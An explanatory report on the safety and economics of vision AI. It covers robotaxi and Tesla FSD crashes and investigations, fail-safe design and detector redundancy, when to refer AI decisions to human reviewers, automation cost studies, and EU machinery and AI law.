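On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved again, dragging her 20 feet underneath it, according to notes by Luu on an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. She survived with serious injuries.

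The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car moved again because it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. It classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over. This injured her further, though pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car. A person under a car is hidden from most of its sensors, so the safer rule after a possible collision with a person is to stay stopped until someone has checked.

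On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise said one reason was that it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

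Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties over what it had told regulators, not over the software's errors. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false one. It also paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the accident was probably only one of the reasons.

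### Investigations and recalls in 2026

The current US investigation most directly about cameras concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes while a driver supervises. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. It also added a monitor meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In some, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

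Tesla concluded from its own analysis that an updated monitor might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Nine is a small number for a system installed in millions of cars, but the true count may be higher because NHTSA could not consistently identify relevant crashes from Tesla's data. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for fog and glare either, because the distance driven in those conditions is not available.

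In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the step that typically comes before a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how soon it then alerts the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise. NHTSA also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

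Waymo's recalls concern failures to obey signs and signals, and it is less clear what part the cameras played. In June 2026 the company recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Robotaxis had again entered closed freeway lanes, and some had not stayed stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

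Days before the November recalls, California barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still developing a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Waymo robotaxis have also passed stopped school buses. In one case NHTSA described, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. Since it stopped at first, it had probably detected the bus, and the error was in what it did next. Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA began to examine a year later whether the fix had worked.

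Most of Waymo's reported school-bus incidents happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix did not end the problem, but it may have reduced the rate. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, so roughly half of the 271 million miles it had driven by the end of June 2026 came after the fix.

### A defined safe state

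Engineers plan for such failures by giving each machine a safe state that it can enter when it can no longer identify what is around it. For most industrial robots, this means stopping. Engineers call the safe state of a self-driving vehicle a minimal risk condition. The NTSB quotes an Arizona order that defines this condition as a reasonably safe state, "such as bringing the vehicle to a complete stop".

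Stopping on a road is not always safe. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cameras were at fault. Moving to the roadside is safer on a fast road, but it can go wrong, as it did with the Cruise car, because the car must perceive its surroundings correctly when its perception may have failed.

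The choice of safe state depends on what has gone wrong. If one camera goes dark, a car can use the others to reach the hard shoulder. If the car may have hit someone, it should not move. A truck that loses all its cameras has to brake in its lane with its hazard lights on, because it cannot see where else to go. If a robot arm has pinned someone against a fixture, a full stop keeps them trapped, so rescuers need a way to release the arm by hand.

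### Monitors for unfamiliar images

A machine enters its safe state only if something triggers it. A detector that misses a person usually gives no sign of the error, so engineers add a separate monitor that checks whether the images look normal. An anomaly detector trained on ordinary driving or factory scenes could do this, flagging fog or a smeared lens without identifying what they obscure.

The monitor also has to react early enough. Suppose fog limits visibility to 40 metres and the driver needs three seconds to take over. By the formula above, the car can travel at no more than 25 mph. If it enters the fog at 44 mph, a warning given when an obstacle appears is too late, so the monitor has to slow the car as soon as visibility drops.

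False alarms make early warnings difficult. If a monitor checks 10 images a second and wrongly flags one normal image in 100,000, it raises a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. Engineers can require five abnormal images in a row, but the car travels about 10 metres in that time. This may not remove many false alarms, because successive images are so similar that the same harmless reflection can trigger all five. Uber made the same compromise with its longer, one-second delay.

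A monitor for unfamiliar images also gives no warning when the model fails on an ordinary scene. The road in Tempe was dry and lit by street lamps, but the software still kept changing its classification of what it had detected.

### Safety scanners around robots

Factories can protect people with a sensor that does not need to recognise them, an option that rarely works on the road. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat area around a robot and measures the distance to whatever it hits. If anything enters the protected area, whether a person or a pallet, the robot stops. The scanner also stops the robot if dirt on its window blocks the beam. As with a light curtain, the permitted failure rate then applies to the scanner and the stopping circuit, not to the image model.

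Engineers calculate how far the protected area must extend with a formula from the standard ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C

The scanner's detection area must extend K × T + C from the danger. K is a person's walking speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres a second. T is the time from detection until the robot stops. C allows for an arm that reaches over the beam before the scanner detects the person's legs, and is 1.1 metres for a scanner 25 centimetres above the floor. If the scanner and robot together take half a second, the area must extend 1.9 metres. A one-second delay like Uber's would add another 1.6 metres.

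A car cannot stop for everything within its stopping distance, because that would include parked cars, lamp posts and blowing plastic bags. The car has to work out what each object is and where it is going, so, unlike a robot behind a scanner, it depends on recognition to decide when to stop. Mobile robots that carry goods through a warehouse are closer to the factory case, because they can move slowly enough to stop for any obstacle.

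### Why two detectors may not be enough

A second detector prevents fewer misses if both detectors tend to fail in the same conditions. If each misses 1% of people and their misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000. But suppose 10% of people are seen in glare and all the misses happen there. Each detector then misses 10% of the people in glare. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, both miss 1% of those people, which is 0.1% of all people, or one in 1,000. That is ten times as many, although each detector still misses 1% of people when tested alone.

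More generally, if each misses a share p of people and all the misses fall in a share g of the time,

share missed by both = p² / g

If glare is present 1% of the time and accounts for all of each detector's 1% miss rate, both detectors miss everyone who appears in glare, and the second adds nothing. To find such overlaps, engineers have to test the detectors together and record whom both missed in each condition. By the zero-failure rule, showing that fewer than 0.01% of people are missed by both detectors requires testing about 30,000 people without a joint miss, and enough of those people have to appear in glare.

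Two cameras from different makers will probably fail together when the sun is low. Pairing a camera with radar works better because glare does not affect radar, though radar gives a coarser picture. However, different sensors do not help if they feed the same faulty software. Uber's car had three kinds of sensor, but one program combined their output and kept discarding the woman's track. Volvo's emergency braking, which was off, could have provided a separate decision.

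A supervising driver can also fail at the same moment as the camera. Low sun dazzles people too, and fog hides a stopped car from both the driver and the camera. In the conditions NHTSA is investigating, the driver is therefore a weaker backup than a clear-day test would suggest, especially if the warning comes late.

### The price of needless stops

A system with two detectors also needs a rule for which reports stop the machine. The table compares several rules, assuming that each detector misses 1% of people and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes, and that false alarms are independent throughout.

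| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses if all occur in glare | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Stop if either of two reports | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.99% |
| Stop only if both report | 1.99% | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| Stop if two of three report | 0.03% | 0.28% | 0.03% |

Stopping on either report prevents the most misses but nearly doubles the false alarms. The two-of-three rule reduces both, but it requires a third sensor and loses much of its advantage when the detectors share a weakness. The best rule depends on the consequences of a needless stop. A robot that halts for a few seconds loses only a little production, so a factory can reasonably stop on either report. If needless stops are too frequent, though, staff will be tempted to bypass the scanner.

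On the road, needless braking can cause a crash. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode in the 18 months before the Tempe accident, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these rear-end collisions followed needless braking, but their number helps explain why Uber worried about it.

Tesla's record on sudden braking is more reassuring. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports of sudden braking, and lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, after more than four years. But drivers evidently disliked the braking, and some may switch the system off.

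The threshold formula for the invented production line applies here too. If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 0.01%. Few models can reliably distinguish a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.1%, so a car that followed this rule would brake constantly.

A graded response avoids much of this problem. When the model is uncertain, the car can slow gently from 44 to 30 mph, which halves its stopping distance from about 21 metres to 10 and lets the model process more images before a decision is needed. If the alarm is false, the passengers lose a few seconds and the driver behind has time to react. Uber's software had no such intermediate response in an emergency. It delayed its response for a second, and then could brake hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely.

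### Bainbridge's irony

Many designs rely on a person for whatever the software cannot handle. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, about control rooms in industries such as chemicals and steel, explains why this often fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore has nothing to do for long periods, then must handle the situations the designers could not automate.

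Lack of practice is part of the problem. A person who seldom controls a process by hand gradually loses the skill and loses track of what the process is doing. When the automation fails, the operator has to work out what is happening and then act, usually under time pressure. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant may do well only because they learned the work by hand, and that their successors will not have had that training.

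Attention also declines. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Automation bias affects people who review a model's advice image by image, but a supervisor of a moving machine may receive no advice and has to notice the failure unaided. The NTSB explains the Tempe accident with similar research, which found that people get worse at detecting an automated system's failures as the system becomes more reliable. The Uber operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and she would have learned from nearly every uneventful lap that looking away was safe.

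A stricter employer could perhaps have prevented the Tempe operator from watching a video. Uber later put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera that alerts the operator after several seconds of looking away. But the camera cannot detect whether an operator who is looking at the road is also thinking about it, and it does not shorten the time the operator needs to understand a situation.

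Another answer is to remove the driver. Waymo's cars have no one at the wheel and a much better injury record than human drivers, so automation does not have to rely on a person in the car in the hardest situations. But the software then has to handle those situations itself, including the police officer's hand signal and the closed lane.

Bainbridge recommended that operators who serve as the backup control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impractical. A test driver could drive part of each route manually and rehearse sudden failures on a closed track. Practice makes a takeover faster and better, but it cannot help when the alarm comes 0.2 seconds before impact, as it did in Tempe.

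## Which decisions should go to the model and which to a person?

Unlike a moving car, an inspection station usually has time for a person to review a doubtful part before it ships. But reviews cost money, and the reviewer may be wrong. A factory can use the cost of each error, the cost of a review and the chance that the part is defective to work out when a review is worthwhile.

### Pass, reject or ask

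Suppose, as before, that a miss on the invented line costs €500 and a false alarm €5. An inspector can also study the part's picture on a screen for €1, which pays for 72 seconds at €50 an hour. Assume for now that the inspector is always right. If q is the probability that the part is defective, the expected costs are

pass: 500 × q

reject: 5 × (1 − q)

refer: 1

Referring a part costs less than passing it when q is above 0.2%, and less than rejecting it when q is below 80%, so the model should pass parts below 0.2%, reject those above 80% and refer the rest. Engineers call this Chow's reject option, after C. K. Chow, who worked on the problem in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. In that name, "reject" means the machine makes no decision, not that it scraps the part.

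Real inspectors make mistakes. If an inspector misses a share m of the defective parts they review, and a review costs c_review, referring costs c_review + m × c_miss × q. The limits become

refer if q > c_review / ((1 − m) × c_miss)

and q < (c_false − c_review) / (c_false + m × c_miss)

If the inspector misses 15% of defects, the model should refer only parts whose probability of being defective is between about 0.24% and 5%. The upper limit falls so far because the inspector can pass a defective part that the model would have rejected. If a part is 50% likely to be defective, rejecting it costs €2.50 on average. Referring it costs an average of €38.50, because there is a 7.5% chance that the part is defective and the inspector passes it.

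Cheaper reviews barely change the upper limit. If a five-second glance costing 7 cents worked just as well, the lower limit would drop to about 0.016%, but the upper limit would rise only to about 6%. The upper limit would rise much further, to about 72%, if a false alarm meant scrapping a sound part worth €200.

To see what referral saves, suppose the model sorts a batch of 10,000 parts into four groups. When it decides alone with a threshold of 1%, it makes its usual 5 misses and 198 false alarms.

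| Probability of a defect | Parts | Defective | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,207 | 1 | Pass |
| 0.8% | 500 | 4 | Refer |
| 2.6% | 193 | 5 | Refer |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | Reject |

The next table adds up the cost of errors and reviews, again with an inspector who misses 15% of defects.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides alone | 0 | €3,490 |
| Model refers the two middle groups | 693 | €1,918 |
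| Inspector reviews everything the model would reject | 293 | €9,918 |
| Inspector reviews every part | 10,000 | €17,500 |

Referral nearly halves the cost. Having an inspector recheck every reject, a common arrangement, nearly triples it, because the inspector passes 14 defective parts that the model had caught. A real inspector would probably miss fewer of the obvious defects in the 90% group. But even if they passed only 1 in 100 of those, rechecking every reject would still cost slightly more than letting the model decide every case.

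Inspectors may also miss more than 15% of the defects among the referred parts. Only 9 of the 693 parts are defective, which makes defects about as rare as the targets that people missed 30% of the time in the search experiment described earlier. At that miss rate, the model should refer only parts with a defect probability between about 0.29% and 2.6%. If inspectors can't check every referred part, they should start with those closest to 1%, where passing and rejecting cost the same and a second opinion is worth most.

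### Why the probabilities have to stay accurate

The rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the parts it gives a 1% chance of being defective are defective. Its estimates also have to be accurate at very low probabilities, since the choice between passing a part and referring it to a person depends on telling 0.1% from 0.3%. To confirm that fewer than 0.24% of the parts it passes are defective, someone would have to inspect about 1,270 of them without finding a defect.

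A change in the defect rate can make the model's probabilities inaccurate even if the pictures look the same. Suppose a worn tool raises the share of defective parts from 1% to 4%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that each part is defective rise about fourfold, so a part to which the model gives a 0.2% probability of being defective now has a probability of about 0.8%. The model passes this part when it should refer it to a person. An engineer who knows the new defect rate can correct this by multiplying the odds for every part by the same factor.

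A change in lighting is harder to correct because it does not shift every part's odds by the same factor. The model may pass scratched parts without referring them to an inspector, or refer so many sound parts that inspectors have less time for each. Conformal calibration does not correct for such changes.

Recalibrating means checking the model's probabilities against parts whose true condition is known. These need to include parts the model passes with confidence, as well as those it refers to inspectors. The factory can send inspectors a random 1% of the confidently passed parts, or about 92 a day, for €92 a day. But if poor light let 15 more defective parts a day into that group, inspectors would find one of them only about every seven or eight days. Running reference parts through the station each shift would give an earlier warning.

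### A test with fact-checkers

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) tested referral directly. Its participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, rather than inspecting images. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers recalibrated its answers so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

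In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw the AI's probability, could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The researchers then plotted how often people were right at each level of the AI's probability. This curve serves the same purpose as the 15% miss rate in the example above, but it comes from measurement. A factory could draw its own curve from records of how inspectors judged parts at each defect probability.

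When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

In the second stage, new participants each judged 40 statements under five arrangements. The table shows four of these and the results for the AI alone. In the fifth, people saw only whether the AI's probability was low, medium or high, and did about as well as those who saw the exact figure.

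| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its help | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its help | 74.9% |

The best arrangement let the AI settle the cases it was confident about and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probability in those uncertain cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Referring only the uncertain cases to people also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20 when people saw the AI's probability, and to 16 when they did not.

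Automating the confident cases helped because people gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Someone who combined the AI's probability correctly with their own evidence would do at least as well on average as the AI alone, so automating would save time but not improve accuracy. The participants mostly erred by overrating their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1 points. The drop in effort had little effect on the quality of their evidence.

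Factory inspectors may have different biases. Earlier research co-written by Agarwal and Moehring found that professional radiologists distrusted the AI but did not overrate themselves. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do.

The 33% and 69% limits do not carry over to inspection either. The experiment weighted both kinds of error equally and ignored the time people spent, so the uncertain range lay around 50%. On the invented line, where a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, that range lies around 1%. About 65% of the statements in the experiment were true, so neither answer was rare. The researchers had also calibrated the AI's probabilities on the same collection of statements they used in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate when conditions change slowly. That could work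 for dust on a lens, but not for a lamp that fails during a shift.

### What changes when the AI improves

Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to predict how the best arrangement would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, the model classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. The best arrangement would refer 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the model alone. If people decided every case after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

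These are calculations, not a new experiment, and they assume that people would respond to the new model as they did to the old one. Some of the remaining errors also come from the official answers rather than the AI. The researchers checked 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that answer wrong or ambiguous in 12.

Equal accuracy gains can be worth very different amounts. In fact-checking, a gain of 0.4 percentage points means four fewer errors per 1,000 statements. On the invented production line, four fewer errors per 1,000 parts would save €2,000 if they were misses but €20 if they were false alarms.

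Referring doubtful parts to a person also reduces the value of a better model. Replacing the current model with a perfect one would save the invented line €3,490 per 10,000 parts if the current model decides alone, but only €1,918 if it refers doubtful parts. With 250 batches of that size a year, the most the factory should pay for a perfect model falls from about €870,000 a year to about €480,000.

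### Which visual jobs are worth automating?

Even a very accurate model may cost more than the people it replaces. Svanberg, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), estimated how often this is true in US businesses. They searched nearly 20,000 descriptions of work tasks and found 414 that image-reading AI might do, such as inspecting products or interpreting scans. For each task, they compared five years of labour costs with the cost of building and running a system as accurate as a worker would need to be. They based the required accuracy on a survey of people familiar with the jobs.

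Vision tasks made up 1.6% of all pay in US non-farm businesses. If each firm built its own system, only 23% of that pay was worth automating, or 0.4% of all pay.

Their example of a small bakery shows why the share is so low. Five bakers earn $48,000 each, and checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their work. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a typical system needed $1.77 million of engineering work at the start and $243,000 a year for maintenance, excluding data and computing costs. The system could recognise spoiled ingredients well and still cost far more than it saved.

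### The rising cost of accuracy

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a follow-up from partly the same team, let firms choose how accurate their system should be. A firm can buy a less accurate model and keep people for the work it cannot do. The total cost is

cost = labour cost × (1 − δ × r) + cost of the AI system

Here δ is the share of the job that depends on vision, and r is the share of that visual work that the AI replaces. In full automation r is 1, and in partial automation it lies between 0 and 1. A firm should improve its model until the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves.

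To estimate r, Li and colleagues use cross-entropy loss, a measure of how much doubt remains after a prediction, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. They calculate

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, H_AI is the uncertainty left after the model answers, and H_required is the uncertainty left after a worker of normal accuracy answers. The ratio r = (H_task − H_AI)/(H_task − H_required) is the model's reduction in uncertainty as a share of the worker's. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, H_task is 0.69 nats. If H_AI is 0.25 and H_required is 0.10, then r is 0.44/0.59, or about 75%. If vision makes up 80% of the job, the firm saves about 60% of its labour cost.

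The formula assumes that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they have to resolve. Li and colleagues base this on psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose when there was more uncertainty. The assumption fits inspection poorly because an inspector has to look at every part, however few are defective. If 1% of parts are defective, H_task is only 0.056, about a twelfth of its value when half are defective, but the inspector is unlikely to work 12 times as fast. The formula also does not account for whether the model can identify doubtful parts. If it cannot, an inspector has to look at all the parts to find its mistakes.

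To measure the cost of accuracy, the team adapted an image model to new tasks in 80 combinations of model size, number of training images and number of categories. They then fitted the formula

loss = e^k × (α / D^a + β / T^b + σ / M^c + G)

where D is the number of images, T the number of training steps, M the number of adjustable values in the model, and the other letters are fitted constants. Each fraction shrinks as its input grows, but more and more slowly.

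The table shows the share of visual work that a small and a medium-sized system each replace, where 100% would mean perfect performance. The medium-sized system uses four times as many images, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large. Training it takes about 100 times as much computing, because computation grows with both the number of steps and model size.

| Task | Small system | Medium-sized system |
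|---|---|---|
| Two categories, such as sound or defective | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| 500 categories | 35.1% | 75.1% |

A hundredfold increase in training computation adds about 11 percentage points on the two-category task. At the medium size, using 1% more of everything would increase the work replaced by only about 0.04%. A firm can often save more by leaving the last part of the work to people.

The general pattern of diminishing returns is well established, but the fitted formula becomes unreliable near perfect accuracy, where many factories need it most. Its constant G is negative, so with enough data and computing it predicts a loss below zero, which is impossible. Li and colleagues do not claim that the formula holds far outside the range they tested, and they tested it on everyday photographs, in which telling objects apart may be much easier than finding a hairline crack. Svanberg and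 colleagues' cost model similarly had no data on systems more than 95% accurate, although about 40% of the tasks required higher accuracy.

### Eleven per cent or nearly everything

To apply their model to the US economy, Li and colleagues combined official wage and employment figures with a survey of 3,778 people about 420 vision tasks. GPT-4o estimated how many categories each task involved and how much of it was visual, and five researchers reviewed its estimates.

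If each firm builds its own system, 10.8% of the visual part of these tasks, measured by pay, is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for only 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, but the few that would automate something are large employers.

The share is lower than the earlier 23%, even though firms now have an extra option. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, but several of their assumptions make AI less attractive. They assume higher engineering costs, at $2.14 million initially and $295,000 a year, and retraining of each model six times a year instead of once. They also require the accuracy of a typical worker instead of the worst acceptable one, and estimate differently how many people in each firm do a given job. The two figures are therefore not evidence that automation became less worthwhile between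 2024 and 2026.

In Li and colleagues' model, the proportion of pay worth automating rises from 10.8% to 96.7% if all firms in the same narrow industry share one system per task. With one system per task for the whole economy, it reaches 99.6%, of which 95.8 points are full automation. Their claim that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome therefore depends heavily on firms not sharing systems. Svanberg and colleagues also found a large effect, with 88% of pay worth automating if the whole economy shared systems.

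These figures are upper limits, because they assume that every firm doing a task can use the same system. Svanberg and colleagues point out that a model that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, that firms may refuse to share data, and that persuading thousands of them to join a service is expensive. Factories can share cameras, software and engineers through a supplier, but each still needs its own thresholds and tests, and pictures of its own products. A factory will therefore probably gain less from sharing than the 96.7% figure suggests, but much more than from building everything alone.

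### Will cheaper AI change the result?

Cheaper computing alone would not change the result much, because engineering work makes up a large part of the cost. At the prices Li and colleagues use, engineering costs about $3.5 million over five years. If an inspector costs a factory $70,000 a year, the system would have to replace about 11 full-time inspectors to cover the engineering alone.

Svanberg and colleagues changed their cost assumptions one at a time, and no single change raised the share worth automating from 23% to more than 33%. When they assumed free data, free computing and a much smaller engineering team, the share reached 49%. Even this stripped-down system would cost a firm about $720,000 over five years, far more than the bakery could save.

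Engineering costs may now be falling quickly too. Both papers take their estimates of these costs from a single IBM project, which forecast demand rather than read images. Li and colleagues raise that project's cost by about 21.5% to reflect wage growth since 2018, but they do not allow for AI coding tools, which let engineers do more in the same time, as they did for the runner-up in the 2026 verification contest. Factories can also avoid much of the training cost by using a detector such as PatchCore, though they still have to install, test and maintain it.

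Svanberg and colleagues expected progress in general-purpose models to slow, and doubted that such models would replace specialised ones. The slowdown looks doubtful after the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol. Their stronger argument is that a general-purpose model is unlikely to have been trained on images of a manufacturer's own parts, so someone still has to give it examples.

In the fastest scenario, system costs halve every year from 2022, and tasks accounting for half of the pay for vision work become worth automating by 2026. If costs fall by 10% a year, the share is still below half in 2042. Neither paper measures how fast the full cost of an inspection system has fallen, so the 11% figure is best treated as an estimate for expensive, custom-built systems, not as a limit on what factories can automate today.

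### Neither estimate prices costly errors

Both headline figures come from comparing the cost of AI with the cost of labour. They account for errors only through the accuracy that survey respondents considered normal or acceptable. Neither paper assigns a higher cost to missing a crack in a brake part than to scrapping a sound part, and Li and colleagues list the cost of errors as a subject for future work.

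This makes accuracy a poor standard for rare defects. The average answer in the earlier survey implied a required accuracy of 92%. A camera that passed every part on the hypothetical line, defective ones included, would easily meet that requirement.

The cost of errors can also exceed the labour savings. At €1 per review, a factory that stopped having people check every part would save €10,000 per 10,000 parts. The lighting change described earlier adds €11,460 to the cost of the model's errors, which is more than the saving. If a defect that reaches a customer costs €41,000, as in the earlier example, one extra such defect every four days would also cancel the saving.

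Including errors would sometimes make automation look better. The inspector who misses 15% of defects lets through 15 defective parts per 10,000, while the model on its own misses 5 in good light. A comparison based only on labour leaves out this difference, which is worth €5,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the benefits of systems more accurate than people. Some tasks that they class as not worth automating may therefore be worth automating for the reduction in errors alone, while others that look profitable could lose money after a single recall.

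## What do safety law and liability require?

Under EU safety law, the requirements for two identical cameras may differ greatly depending on their use. A camera that sorts scratched parts from sound ones faces almost no accuracy requirements, so the factory can choose its own balance between misses and false alarms. If a camera stops a robot when a worker comes near, its supplier must show that it is safe before selling it, and from January 2027 will often need an outside body to check this.

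### What makes a camera a safety device

The main rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers robots, presses, forklifts and most other machines, but not cars or aircraft. It defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Stopping a robot when a person is near fits this definition, but removing a scratched part from a belt does not.

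The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, explains that an AI system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function.

A camera that looks for cracks in brake discs is harder to classify, because a missed crack could kill a driver. Under the amended Act, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its job is quality control (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But a safety component must be part of something, and this camera is part of the inspection machine, not the brake. It therefore probably falls outside the definition, though its supplier cannot be sure until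 an authority or court decides.

### When an outside body has to check

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but for six categories of product the Machinery Regulation requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government. Two of the six concern machine learning. They are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and machines with such systems built in. The European Union lists only products that pose a serious risk and meet a further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk.

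Lawyers and engineers disagree about what "self-evolving" means. On a narrow reading, it covers only models that keep learning in use, which excludes most factory models because they stay fixed after installation. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours a broader reading that can include models trained in advance. That reading would give certification companies more work, but it also fits the law's focus on functions whose behaviour comes from training data.

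The dispute currently makes little practical difference for a camera that detects people. Person-detecting devices are on a second, less strict list, and their manufacturers may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially recognised as a way to comply with a law. No harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation covers AI yet, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), so the supplier needs a notified body under either reading. Once such standards exist, the narrow reading would let suppliers of fixed models approve their own products.

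The European Commission is writing a guide that could settle the question in practice, though it won't be legally binding. In October 2026 its editors had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

In a common form of assessment, the notified body examines one design and its documentation, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches that design. The certificate lasts up to five years. If a robot contains a learned safety system, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). This keeps costs down, but a robot with a reliable camera can still be unsafe if its arm takes longer to stop than the engineers assumed. The manufacturer remains responsible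 for the whole machine.

A factory that builds a robot cell for its own use is legally a manufacturer, with the same duties as a company that sells one. It also takes on those duties if it changes a machine in a way the original maker did not plan and the change increases a risk enough to require new guards or protective devices. Retraining a person detector on the factory's own images could count as such a change if the new model missed more people.

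### What the machine has to do

The Machinery Regulation requires that control systems withstand foreseeable external influences and that errors in their logic not lead to hazardous situations. Read literally, these requirements would rule out any image model that ever misses a person, but the regulation accepts that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective. The design must then come as close as possible. The regulation sets no maximum failure rate; engineers take those figures from standards such as ISO 13849-1.

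The regulation sets extra requirements for autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. They must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. For all machines, a log of safety software versions must be available for five years after each upload.

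The regulation also directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A robot whose safety depends on an operator watching it for a whole shift would be hard to reconcile with this rule, and vigilance research suggests such an operator would be a poor safeguard.

### What changed in July 2026

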